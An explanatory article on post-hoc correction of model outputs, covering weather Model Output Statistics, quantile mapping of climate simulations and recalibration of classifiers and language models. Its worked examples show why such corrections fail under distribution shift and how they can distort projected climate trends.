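# Limits of post-hoc statistical correction of model outputs under distribution shift

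## What is post-hoc correction, and what does it take for granted?

Post-hoc correction leaves a finished model unchanged and fits a second, much smaller function to adjust its outputs. Suppose a weather model runs two degrees too warm, on average, for a mountain village. Its developers could look for the cause (the model's terrain may put the village lower than it really is) and rebuild the model, or they could apply a post-hoc correction by subtracting two degrees from every forecast. Climate scientists call this bias correction or bias adjustment. In machine learning, where the outputs are usually probabilities, the common term is recalibration. Weather forecasters call it postprocessing, a term that came into wide use only around 2000, according to Glahn's *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (2020).

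Post-hoc correction fits a function to model outputs and observations from one setting, the source, and applies it to new outputs from another, the target. The two may be the same hospital a month apart, or the climates of 1981–2010 and 2071–2100. Any difference between the source data and the target data counts as distribution shift.

People correct a model's outputs afterward for practical reasons. A hydrologist who wants to know how a river will behave late in this century needs rainfall for one watershed, but global climate models have grid cells of roughly 150 by 150 kilometres (*Should We Use Quantile-Mapping-Based Methods in a Climate Change Context?*, 2025). Regional climate models cover smaller areas in finer detail, but they need heavy computing and expert staff, and their output often has biases of its own. *climQMBC* (Aedo-Quililongo, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) attributes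 the popularity of quantile mapping, the correction climate scientists use most, to its being easy to implement, with few parameters and little computation. The motives in machine learning are similar. People who use a model do not always control its training (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025), and changing the training objective to get better probabilities can make the model less accurate. Fitting the simplest recalibration to a trained network takes a fraction of a second.

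### Where the practice comes from

In 1948 William Klein, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, related five-day rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper air. His method picked the right class of rainfall about two times in three when he used observed maps, but about one time in four when he used maps that forecasters had drawn in advance. The method made no allowance for errors in the forecast maps. Glahn, who recounts this work, concluded in the 1960s that the relation should be fitted to the numerical model's forecasts, so that the equation would also account for the model's systematic errors.

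Glahn and his colleague Dale Lowry called the result Model Output Statistics, or MOS, and their paper of 1972 became its standard definition. By then it was already in service. The Weather Bureau issued its first MOS rain probabilities, for the eastern United States, in February 1969, as Dallavalle (2020) recounts in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. In its original form a MOS forecast is a regression equation:

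Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

Y might be tomorrow's maximum temperature at one airport. The Xs are mostly forecasts from the numerical model, plus some recent observations, and the coefficients a minimize the squared error over an archive of past forecasts.

Machine learning researchers developed the idea separately. Support vector machines are classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities, so Platt (1999) fitted a simple curve after training to convert the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, the method that made recalibration routine for neural networks, comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for calibrating probabilities, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used the same one-number adjustment in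 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

### Quantile mapping

Take ten summer days from a climate model's simulation of the past and ten from the weather station it is meant to represent. Sorted from coolest to warmest, in degrees Celsius, they might be:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
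| Observed | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 29 |

The cumulative distribution function, F, takes a value and returns the share of the data at or below it. Eight of the ten model values are 20 or less, so F_mod(20) = 0.8. A quantile goes the other way, from a share to a value. The 0.8 quantile of the observations is the eighth smallest, 23, and in symbols F_obs⁻¹(0.8) = 23. Quantile mapping chains the two steps:

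x′ = F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x))

A simulated 20 therefore becomes 23, because 20 has the same rank in the model's past as 23 has in the real past. A simulated 12 becomes 10, and 15 stays the same. Correcting only the mean would have added 1.5 degrees to every value, the difference between the two averages (19.2 and 17.7). Quantile mapping also widens the spread, since this model's cool days are too mild and its hot days too cool.

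In practice, this amounts to a lookup table with interpolation between the entries, as *Bias correction of GCM precipitation by quantile mapping* (Cannon, Sobie and Murdock, 2015) describes it. A simulated 21 lies halfway between 20 and 22, so it becomes 24.5, halfway between 23 and 26. But the table ends at 24, and a warming climate will produce days of 27, so someone has to choose a rule for values that the past does not contain. One choice is to keep adding the last correction in the table, 5 degrees, which turns 27 into 32. Another is to fit a smooth theoretical curve to each distribution and read the answer off the curves. The table contains nothing about the future simulation, which is one reason quantile mapping can alter the trend that a model projects.

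The method has other names in the literature, including distribution mapping, statistical transformation and quantile–quantile mapping (Lehner et al., 2023, *Quantile-based bias adjustment for climate change scenarios*).

### Recalibrating a classifier

A classifier sorts an input, such as a photograph, into one of several classes. A neural network classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

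The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the prediction is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

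ECE = Σ (n_bin / n) × |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. Forty have confidence 0.6, and 22 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen.

The Brier score needs no bins. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and it is the average squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, summed over the classes. A forecast of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Many later authors count only one of the two classes in a yes-or-no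 forecast, which halves the numbers.)

The two measures can disagree, as Brier's own example shows. In ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Somebody who had forecast a 30 percent chance of rain all ten times would have scored 0.42, more than twice as bad. Yet that person would have been perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because they would have predicted "no rain" with confidence 0.7 and been correct seven times in ten. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular day. Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with how often rain followed, and advised the forecaster to recalibrate by adjusting his probability scale.

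Most post-hoc correction of classifiers uses one of three methods. All three need a calibration set of labelled cases the model did not train on.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2, they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 (rounded). The order of the classes never changes, so the prediction and the accuracy stay the same and only the confidence changes. T is the value that minimises the average of −log(q) for the true class over the calibration set. It is the same parameter as the "temperature" setting in language models, which users usually set by hand, without labels.

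Platt scaling is for yes-or-no problems. It has two parameters, a slope a and a shift b:

q = σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 if left alone. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3 it becomes 0.67.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the curve, only that it never decreases. Among non-decreasing functions f, it finds the one that minimizes the sum of (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the model's probability for case i and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Suppose five cases have predicted probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the second and third cases, so the method pools them and assigns both their average, 0.5. It assigns 0 to the first case and 1 to the last two, which means that a prediction of 0.7 is corrected to certainty on the basis of only two cases.

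Temperature scaling can overfit small samples too. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the classifier gets every calibration case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every prediction. They suggest forbidding any correction that raises confidence.

Post-hoc correction can work well on the source distribution. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found an ECE of 16.53 percent. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26 percent and isotonic regression to 4.99 percent. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method that refits a full table of weights between the classes, raised the ECE to 25.49 percent. It had to fit about ten thousand numbers using 5,000 images. The paper explicitly assumes that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution.

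### Paired and unpaired data

MOS and all three classifier methods depend on paired data, in which each model output is matched with an observed outcome or a reference label. For example, a forecast issued on Monday for Tuesday is paired with what happened on Tuesday, and a classifier's output for an X-ray is paired with a radiologist's label for the same X-ray.

Days in an ordinary, free-running climate simulation have no such matching observations. Modellers prescribe outside influences such as greenhouse gases and let the simulated weather evolve on its own, so a heatwave in the model may fall in a week when it actually rained. The simulation and the record should share long-term statistics, such as how warm July is on average and how often it passes 30 degrees, and a correction can only be fitted to those. Quantile mapping suits this case because it sorts both columns before comparing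 them, so shuffling the observed days in the table above would not change the mapping.

Something is lost, though, and a little algebra makes it plain. If both distributions are bell-shaped, with means μ and standard deviations σ, quantile mapping reduces to a straight line:

x′ = μ_obs + (σ_obs / σ_mod) × (x − μ_mod)

An ordinary regression on paired data gives almost the same line:

x′ = μ_obs + r × (σ_obs / σ_mod) × (x − μ_mod)

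Regression differs from quantile mapping in using r, the correlation between the model's values and the real outcomes. If the model has no skill, r is zero and the regression returns the observed average every day, so its user can see that the model adds nothing. Quantile mapping doesn't pair the model's values with outcomes, so it can't use r. Even if the model has no skill, quantile mapping returns a series with the right mean and spread.

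### Shift, and the assumption of a stationary bias

Consider a classifier that estimates the chance of lung disease from a chest X-ray. Its surroundings can change in three basic ways.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Suppose the hospital starts to see older patients. More of its X-rays now show aged lungs, but any given X-ray still indicates the same chance of disease. A temperature fitted mostly to young patients was chosen to work on average for the earlier mix, so it may be wrong for older patients.

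Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose a pattern on a chest X-ray is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are sick, a patient with that pattern has a 90 percent chance of disease. In a screening programme where one in ten is sick, the chance is 50 percent. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore correct in the clinic but far too high in the programme, even though sick and healthy lungs look the same in both.

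Conditional shift is a change in how the outcome depends on the input. For example, if doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, an X-ray that used to be labeled diseased may no longer be.

In practice, several things usually change at once. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanner, the frequency of disease and the patient population all differ between source and target.

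A correction can still work after some of these changes. If a model runs two degrees warm in every climate, subtracting two degrees still works after the climate warms by four. The error has to stay the same, and the assumption that it will is usually called the stationary-bias assumption. Cannon and colleagues write that quantile mapping relies on it strongly, "like all statistical postprocessing algorithms", and then set the question aside as beyond their scope. The exact assumption depends on the method. For a correction of the mean, the average error must be the same in the target as in the source. For quantile mapping, the lookup table built from target data, if they were available, would have to match the one built from source data. For a recalibrated classifier, cases with a given score must turn out true as often in the target as in the source.

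Some authors define bias as the part of a model's error that does not vary with time, as Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) mention in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*. The assumption that bias stays constant is then true by definition, but the time-varying error remains. Maraun and colleagues prefer to call any systematic difference between the modelled and real climate a bias, and they allow that it may change.

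Weather forecasters knew about the condition from the start. Glahn and Lowry wrote in 1968 that the numerical model should "still be essentially the same when the technique is used" (quoted in Dallavalle). *What is MOS?*, a guide from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, lists unusual climatic conditions and changes to the model's components among the things that MOS does not account for.

The first of these happened at the US National Weather Service in 2001, a year after it had introduced new MOS equations. Its modellers revised the global forecast model, partly to stop it from predicting tropical storms that never formed. Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll's *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* reports tests of the existing equations on the revised model before its release. In the test for March 2001, the temperature forecasts were about 2°F colder than those from the old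 version at most ranges, and less accurate. This result led the modellers to find a mistake in how the new version handled the reflectivity of snow. They fixed it, but a cold bias remained in the next spring test. The service still adopted the revised model in May, because the reduction in false storm alarms outweighed the loss of temperature accuracy.

Refitting the equations to the most recent and most similar data, from 1999 and 2000, gave the worst forecasts of all the versions tried. The two-year sample was too short and still differed from the new model. A cruder remedy did better. Each day the forecasters subtracted the error of the previous day's 24-hour forecast, at each point of the model's grid, from the new forecast of temperatures aloft. With equations refitted to these corrected temperatures, the forecasts were nearly as accurate at most ranges as those from the old model. This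 remedy also assumes a stationary bias, but only from one day to the next. It needs a new observation every morning, so it can't be used to correct a projection for the 2080s.

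## Which errors can a remapping of outputs remove?

The US National Weather Service had problems in 2001 because its model changed, but some errors survive post-hoc correction even when nothing changes. The correction uses only the model's output, so if a classifier gives two patients a score of 0.7, both get the same corrected score, such as 0.6, even if their actual risks differ.

### Splitting the Brier score

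Take a yes-or-no outcome, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each case then has three probabilities attached to it:

- S is the score the model gives the case.
- C is the share of cases with that score in which the event happens.
- Q is the true probability of the event, given the case's full input.

If the Brier score counts only the "yes" class, its average over all cases, written E, splits like this:

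E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The term with S − C is the calibration error, which resembles the ECE but squares the gaps. The term with C − Q is the grouping loss, which measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same score. The last term is irreducible noise, because outcomes would remain uncertain even if every true probability were known.

The identity follows from squaring S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y), because the cross products drop out on average. Among cases with identical inputs, S, C and Q are constant and Y averages Q, so the two products that contain Q − Y average to zero. The square of Q − Y averages Q(1 − Q) among these cases, which is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability Q. Among cases with the same score, S and C are constant and Q averages C, so the product of S − C and C − Q also averages to zero. *Beyond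 calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives this proof for any number of classes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same split for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability.

The best post-hoc correction reports C for every score, which brings the calibration error to zero. The noise does not change. The grouping loss cannot fall, because cases that shared a score still share one, but it can rise if the correction gives a single value to scores that used to differ. For example, a model might give half its cases 0.6 and the other half 0.8, with both scores matching the observed rates. A correction that sends both to 0.7 keeps the model perfectly calibrated but adds 0.01 to the grouping loss, which is the variance of the two original scores. Perez-Lebel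 and colleagues prove that the increase always equals the variance of C among the scores that the correction merges.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. It is right 80 percent of the time, and every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours. Its Brier score is 0.17. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 reduces the score to 0.16, and no function of the confidence can reduce it further. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss and no noise, because anyone who could recognise the questions that cause the confusion could predict every mistake.

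*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves that, in an idealised two-class problem with bell-shaped data, a single temperature removes all of the calibration error and leaves the rest of the Brier score unchanged.

Many corrections must also preserve the order of the scores, which can leave more error. Suppose the event happens in 70 percent of the cases with a score of 0.4 and in only 30 percent of those with a score of 0.6, and the two sets are equally large. An unrestricted function could map 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3. Isotonic regression can't, because its output never decreases as the score rises. The best it can do is assign 0.5 to both, which makes the Brier score 0.04 higher than with the unrestricted function. Dey and colleagues call this added error the pooling gap.

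### Two groups with the same score

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to everyone in two equally large groups, A and B, and the event happens to 90 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. The event happens to 70 percent of people overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A calibration check doesn't detect the difference between the groups because it only compares the score with the overall event rate, which would also be 70 percent if every person had a 0.7 chance.

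If the model is then used where only 20 percent of people belong to group A, the true rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. A score of 0.7 is now too high by 0.12, even though neither group's true rate has changed. The score was already 0.2 too low for group A and 0.2 too high for group B, but these errors cancelled when the groups were the same size.

| Share of A / B | Score | True rate | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Noise | Brier score |
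|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.218 | 0.258 |
| 20 / 80, refitted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.218 | 0.244 |
| 20 / 80, by group | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.218 |

Refitting the correction on the new population changes 0.7 to 0.58 and restores calibration. But if the mix then returned to 50/50, the refitted score would be 0.12 too low. Reporting 0.9 for group A and 0.5 for group B would be right in any mix, but the correction would need the group as an input.

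For any score, when only the mix of inputs changes, the true rate among cases with that score becomes a new average of their Q values. If those values are all equal, the rate stays the same whatever the mix, so calibration is unaffected. If they range from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate can fall anywhere in that range. Grouping loss in the source therefore measures how exposed a calibrated model is to covariate shift.

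This assumes that the model's input reveals the group. If group A were smokers and nobody had recorded smoking, Q would be 0.7 for everyone in the source, and the 0.04 would count as noise instead of grouping loss. The change in the mix of groups would then alter the relation between input and outcome, making it a conditional shift. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that whether error is irreducible depends on what the inputs contain.

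### Why the ranking stays the same

Many users of a classifier care mainly about how it ranks cases, for example to decide which patients to examine first. The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened scores higher than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half.

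Applying a strictly increasing function to a model's scores cannot change the AUROC. The AUROC is the average result of comparing the score of each case where the event happened with the score of each case where it didn't, and the function keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal. For example, suppose the event happens in cases with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, but not in cases with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Squaring the scores gives 0.81 and 0.36 for the first two cases and 0.49 and 0.04 for the others, so the same three pairs are in the right order.

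The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so it holds in both the source and the target. For language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab (2026) conclude in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that an unchanged ranking is no evidence that a correction still works, because the same ranking is compatible with excellent or terrible probabilities.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling with three or more classes can both change how cases are ranked. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, and the ties it creates can change the AUROC. In the earlier example with five cases, five of the six pairs are in the right order before the correction. Pooling ties the remaining pair at 0.5, which raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 even though the correction adds no information about which of the two cases is positive. In multiclass temperature scaling,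 the new confidence depends on all the logits, not just the old confidence, so two cases can change places. A prediction with one rival class one logit behind has a confidence of 0.73, and a prediction with ten rivals three logits behind has 0.67. With T = 0.5, these become 0.88 and 0.98.

A correction that preserves the order of scores can still change decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. Dey and colleagues simulated a rule that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest for review. When they refitted the correction for harder mathematics problems, the highest score that one model, Qwen, could receive fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516. The rule went from accepting 73 percent of Qwen's answers to accepting none.

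### How much grouping loss do trained models have?

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration error because nobody can observe Q for a single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take cases with about the same confidence and divide them into regions with a decision tree that uses the network's internal representation of the input. They then compare the network's accuracy across regions, using separate data for the division and the comparison. If accuracy differs by more than chance would explain, the cases differ in a way that the confidence doesn't reflect. The method misses any variation inside a region, so the true loss may be larger.

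One study measured grouping loss in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images were 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on these images, and isotonic regression did not reduce it. After the correction, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same networks had little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a text classifier trained on five topics from a question-and-answer site had detectable grouping loss on five new topics but not on the familiar ones.

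A language model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for some groups, even on ordinary questions. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and derived a confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, the confidence was close to the share of correct answers. It was also satisfactory for Americans and for French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss on birth dates was tiny, about 0.002 out of a Brier score of 0.114. Grouping loss averages squared errors over all cases, so a group with 2 percent of the cases, whose confidence is wrong by 0.3, adds only about 0.002.

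Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of questions on which a language model makes similar calibration errors, without defining the groups in advance. They trained a small network to place questions near each other if the model made similar errors on them, and then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood. They tested 48 combinations of twelve language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of these, they found one overconfident and one underconfident region, and the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held 41 percent of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse where it had been good. Other combinations had mostly uniform overconfidence, which a single correction curve can fix.

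To measure what is lost by relying on a single confidence score, Dey and colleagues trained a predictor of correctness on the internal states of four small language models, then approximated its output with a non-decreasing function of each model's original confidence. On 3,270 yes-or-no questions, the predictor had a lower Brier score than the approximation for all four models, by 0.012 to 0.017. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, they could establish a difference for only one model.

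The decision threshold determines whether grouping loss matters. In the two-group example, a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 0.4 should treat both groups, so a score of 0.7 leads to the right decision for all. If the threshold is 0.6, the same score leads the doctor to treat group B unnecessarily. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that the loss from grouping is greatest when the calibrated probability equals the threshold. They also compared ways to correct six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Isotonic regression, the simplest, led to better decisions than the more elaborate recalibration methods. Retraining the model's last layer did better still, as did training a new model on the inputs and the old scores, though the most demanding version took about ten million times as much computation as isotonic regression.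 Fitting a separate correction to each region of the inputs took less computation but gave smaller gains. Chen and colleagues do something similar with groups of questions. Retraining, adding a new model and correcting by region or group all use information about the case that the score does not contain.

### The same limit in climate models

Quantile mapping never reverses the order of two values, so the hottest simulated day stays among the hottest and heavy rain stays on the dates when the model simulated it. Maraun and colleagues illustrate the consequences with four errors in simulations of the present climate, and also describe two cases about future storm tracks and mountain snow.

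Climate models often produce too many days with a trace of rain, and quantile mapping can correct this. If it rains on 60 days in 100 in the model and on 40 at the weather station, quantile mapping sets the 20 wet days with the least rain to dry. The excess drizzle is an error of scale because the days with the least simulated rain are the ones that ought to be dry. Removing it also makes the lengths of dry spells more realistic, typically for spells of up to about 20 days.

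Errors in longer dry spells often remain after correction. Models tend to underestimate how long high-pressure systems stay in place, and a coarse model may represent a sheltered valley as exposed ground. Suppose a model simulates 1 mm of rain on day 10 and 15 mm on day 20 of what should be a 40-day dry spell. The correction removes the drizzle but not the 15 mm, which leaves two spells of about 20 days. Maraun and colleagues corrected a simulation of 1971–2000 at four European stations. At Tafjord in Norway, long winter dry spells remained too rare. At Constanța in Romania, the distribution improved, which can happen by chance when the correction joins short spells into long ones. At Sion in Switzerland, the correction introduced errors in the number of short spells, and in Rome it produced summer dry spells that were too long.

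El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, brings extreme rain to Peru's coast. One global model reproduced El Niño itself reasonably well, but its extreme rain at the town of Piura did not cluster in El Niño years. Quantile mapping matched the distribution of daily rain for 1976–2000 perfectly, but the downpours still came in the wrong years, because the correction converts a given amount of simulated rain to the same new value whether or not it falls in an El Niño year.

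In California the trouble is that two places share one simulated temperature. Fresno lies in the Central Valley at about 90 metres, and Three Rivers lies 70 kilometres away at about 400 metres. Fresno is 2 degrees warmer on average, but on about 7 percent of spring days there is an inversion, with colder air in the valley than above it. The grid of the global model is too coarse for this. If quantile mapping starts from the same simulated temperature x for both places, and all the distributions are bell-shaped, the difference between the corrected temperatures is

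x′₁ − x′₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) + ((σ₁ − σ₂) / σ_mod) × (x − μ_mod)

where μ₁, μ₂, σ₁ and σ₂ are the observed means and standard deviations at the two places. When the two spreads are similar, the last term nearly disappears, and the corrected series has Fresno about 2 degrees warmer every day. Each place has its own correction here, as each group had in the last row of the table above. That is enough to give each the right average and spread, but it cannot create differences between days that the model never simulated. Maraun and colleagues suggest that such terrain may need methods that add random local variation. These could produce inversions about as often as they occur, though not on days that the model had predicted.

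## Why does quantile mapping change the trends a climate model projects?

Quantile mapping fits its lookup table to the past and applies the same table to the future. If the model projects that each of the ten summer days in the first table will be 2 degrees warmer, the simulated values become 14, 16, 17 and so on up to 26. The corrected values then average 22.25 degrees, assuming the last correction in the table, 5 degrees, is also added to the 26. The corrected past averages 19.2 degrees, so the model's 2 degrees of warming have become about 3.

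The table corrects a value according to its size alone. In the simulated past, the second-hottest of the ten days was 22 degrees, and the model was 4 degrees too cool on such days. If the model projects 4 degrees of warming, a 22-degree day becomes ordinary, but the table still adds the 4 degrees meant for hot days.

### The ratio of two spreads

When both distributions are bell-shaped, the table is the straight line from the first section, with a slope of σ_obs / σ_mod. It turns the model's past average, μ_mod, into μ_obs. If the model projects a change Δ, its future average is μ_mod + Δ, which becomes μ_obs + (σ_obs / σ_mod) × Δ. The corrected change is the difference between the two results:

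corrected change = (σ_obs / σ_mod) × Δ

For the ten summer days, the standard deviation is 5.5 degrees in the observations and 3.5 in the model, so the formula multiplies any warming by about 1.6. The table gave slightly less because its entries do not lie exactly on a line. The formula does not contain either average, so whether the model runs warm or cold does not affect the trend. Quantile mapping amplifies the trend if the model varies too little and reduces it if the model varies too much.

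The two standard deviations mostly describe how much the weather varies from one day to the next. The change Δ comes largely from the simulated response to greenhouse gases, which involves different physical processes. Pierce, Cayan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Improved Bias Correction Techniques for Hydrological Simulations of Climate Change* that a purely statistical method cannot separate day-to-day variability from the trend, so when it shrinks a model's excessive daily swings, it shrinks the trend as well.

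People usually quote rainfall changes in percent, so the averages matter too. Dividing each change by its own average shows that the correction multiplies a percentage change by the observed ratio of spread to average, σ_obs/μ_obs, divided by the model's ratio, σ_mod/μ_mod. If a model produces twice the real rainfall with twice the real spread, the correction halves the projected increase in millimetres but leaves the percentage increase unchanged.

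Maurer and Pierce (2014), in *Bias correction can modify climate model simulated precipitation changes without adverse effect*, give a version that needs no bell shape. They follow the median. Let p be the rank that the model's future median would have had in the model's past. Quantile mapping then multiplies the change in the median by

(O_p − O_0.5) / (M_p − M_0.5)

where O and M are observed and modelled quantiles from the past. In the ten-day example, a median that rises from 17 to 20 in the model rises from 18 to 23 after correction, and the ratio is 5/3. The ratio cannot be negative, so in this simple case the correction never turns a wetter future into a drier one.

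The size of the distortion also depends on which days go into the table. Suppose a model has the right day-to-day spread within each month but too small a difference between summer and winter. A separate table for each month leaves the trend unchanged, because the modelled and observed spreads match within each month. A single table for the whole year amplifies the trend, because the model's yearly spread is too narrow. *Pitfalls in using statistical bias-correction methods to characterize climate change impacts* compares seven correction methods on 29 global models, with the record left whole or split by season or month. Both the method and the split could change the projected trend and its seasonal pattern, especially for rainfall, and did so even in models with little initial bias.

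### A worked case for rainfall

Cannon and colleagues take an example from Maurer and Pierce in which the model has the right average and the wrong spread. Observed rainfall has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. The model's past has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10.5, and its future has a mean of 42 with the same spread, an increase of 40 percent. The bell-shaped formula gives a corrected future mean of

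30 + (15 / 10.5) × (42 − 30) = 47.1

which is an increase of 57 percent. Daily rainfall is not bell-shaped, since it cannot be negative and a few very wet days stretch the distribution upward, so Cannon and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have that lopsided shape. Quantile mapping then produced an increase of 58.6 percent. Maurer and Pierce had found 56 percent with their own synthetic data.

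In one example, the 80th percentile of the model's future values was 55.7, which equaled the 95th percentile of its past values. Quantile mapping therefore replaced it with 63.7, the 95th percentile of the observations. This increased the projected change at the 80th percentile from 15.6 to 21.2, while the change at the 20th percentile increased only from 7.4 to 8.6.

The distortion is not the same in both directions. When Maurer and Pierce made the model project a 40 percent fall in rainfall, the corrected fall was 39 percent, although the bell-shaped formula would have made it 57. Near zero the observed values crowd together, so the table is flatter among the light amounts than among the heavy ones. An ensemble in which half the models project more rain and half project less will therefore come out wetter after correction if all of them vary too little. (One later sentence in Cannon and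 colleagues' paper gives the opposite rule, that too much variance in the model inflates the trend. Their own example and the formula both contradict it.)

### Three global models over Canada

Cannon and colleagues then corrected daily rain and snow over Canada from three global models, MIROC5, CanESM2 and CCSM4, under a scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions. They fitted a separate table for each grid cell and month using data from 1971–2000, pooling each month with the months before and after it. For days with values beyond the end of a table, they applied the table's last correction.

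The study first checked quantile mapping against past observations. For each grid cell, it computed eleven yearly statistics, such as the wettest day, the longest dry spell and the total from very wet days. It compared their distribution with the observed one using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. With the raw models, the median share of grid cells that passed was between 40 and 60 percent. After quantile mapping, it was above 99.5 percent in the years used for fitting and 91 percent in years held back for testing (1950–1970 and 2001–2005).

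For rarer events, the table gives the projected change since 1971–2000 in the one-day total that the yearly maximum exceeds once in 20 years on average. This total was estimated in each grid cell by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the yearly maxima. The changes are for the median grid cell, shown as a range over the three models.

| Period | Raw models | After quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|
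| 2011–2040 | +5% to +8% | +11% to +15% |
| 2041–2070 | +10% to +18% | +19% to +28% |
| 2071–2100 | +18% to +37% | +29% to +53% |

The difference was far larger at single grid cells. In every model and period, some corrected increases exceeded 300 percent, and in MIROC5 the largest reached 573 percent by the end of the century. The largest increase in the raw MIROC5 output was 117 percent.

Cannon and colleagues have a physical reason to doubt the corrected trends, though they do not claim that the raw ones are realistic. The water vapour in a column of air increases by about 7 percent per degree of warming, and the median projected winter warming for northern Canada by 2100 is about 10 degrees. Compounded over that warming, water vapour would roughly double, whereas an increase of 573 percent means nearly seven times the original amount. Increases above 300 percent are also larger than expected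 from the steeper rates seen in some observations of heavy rain.

Most of the worst cases occur because the models have too little variance. In every grid cell where quantile mapping raised the projected change by more than 300 percentage points, the model had underestimated the past variance of the yearly maxima. The same was true of 68 percent of the cells where quantile mapping raised the change by more than 200 points, so something else must have contributed in the rest.

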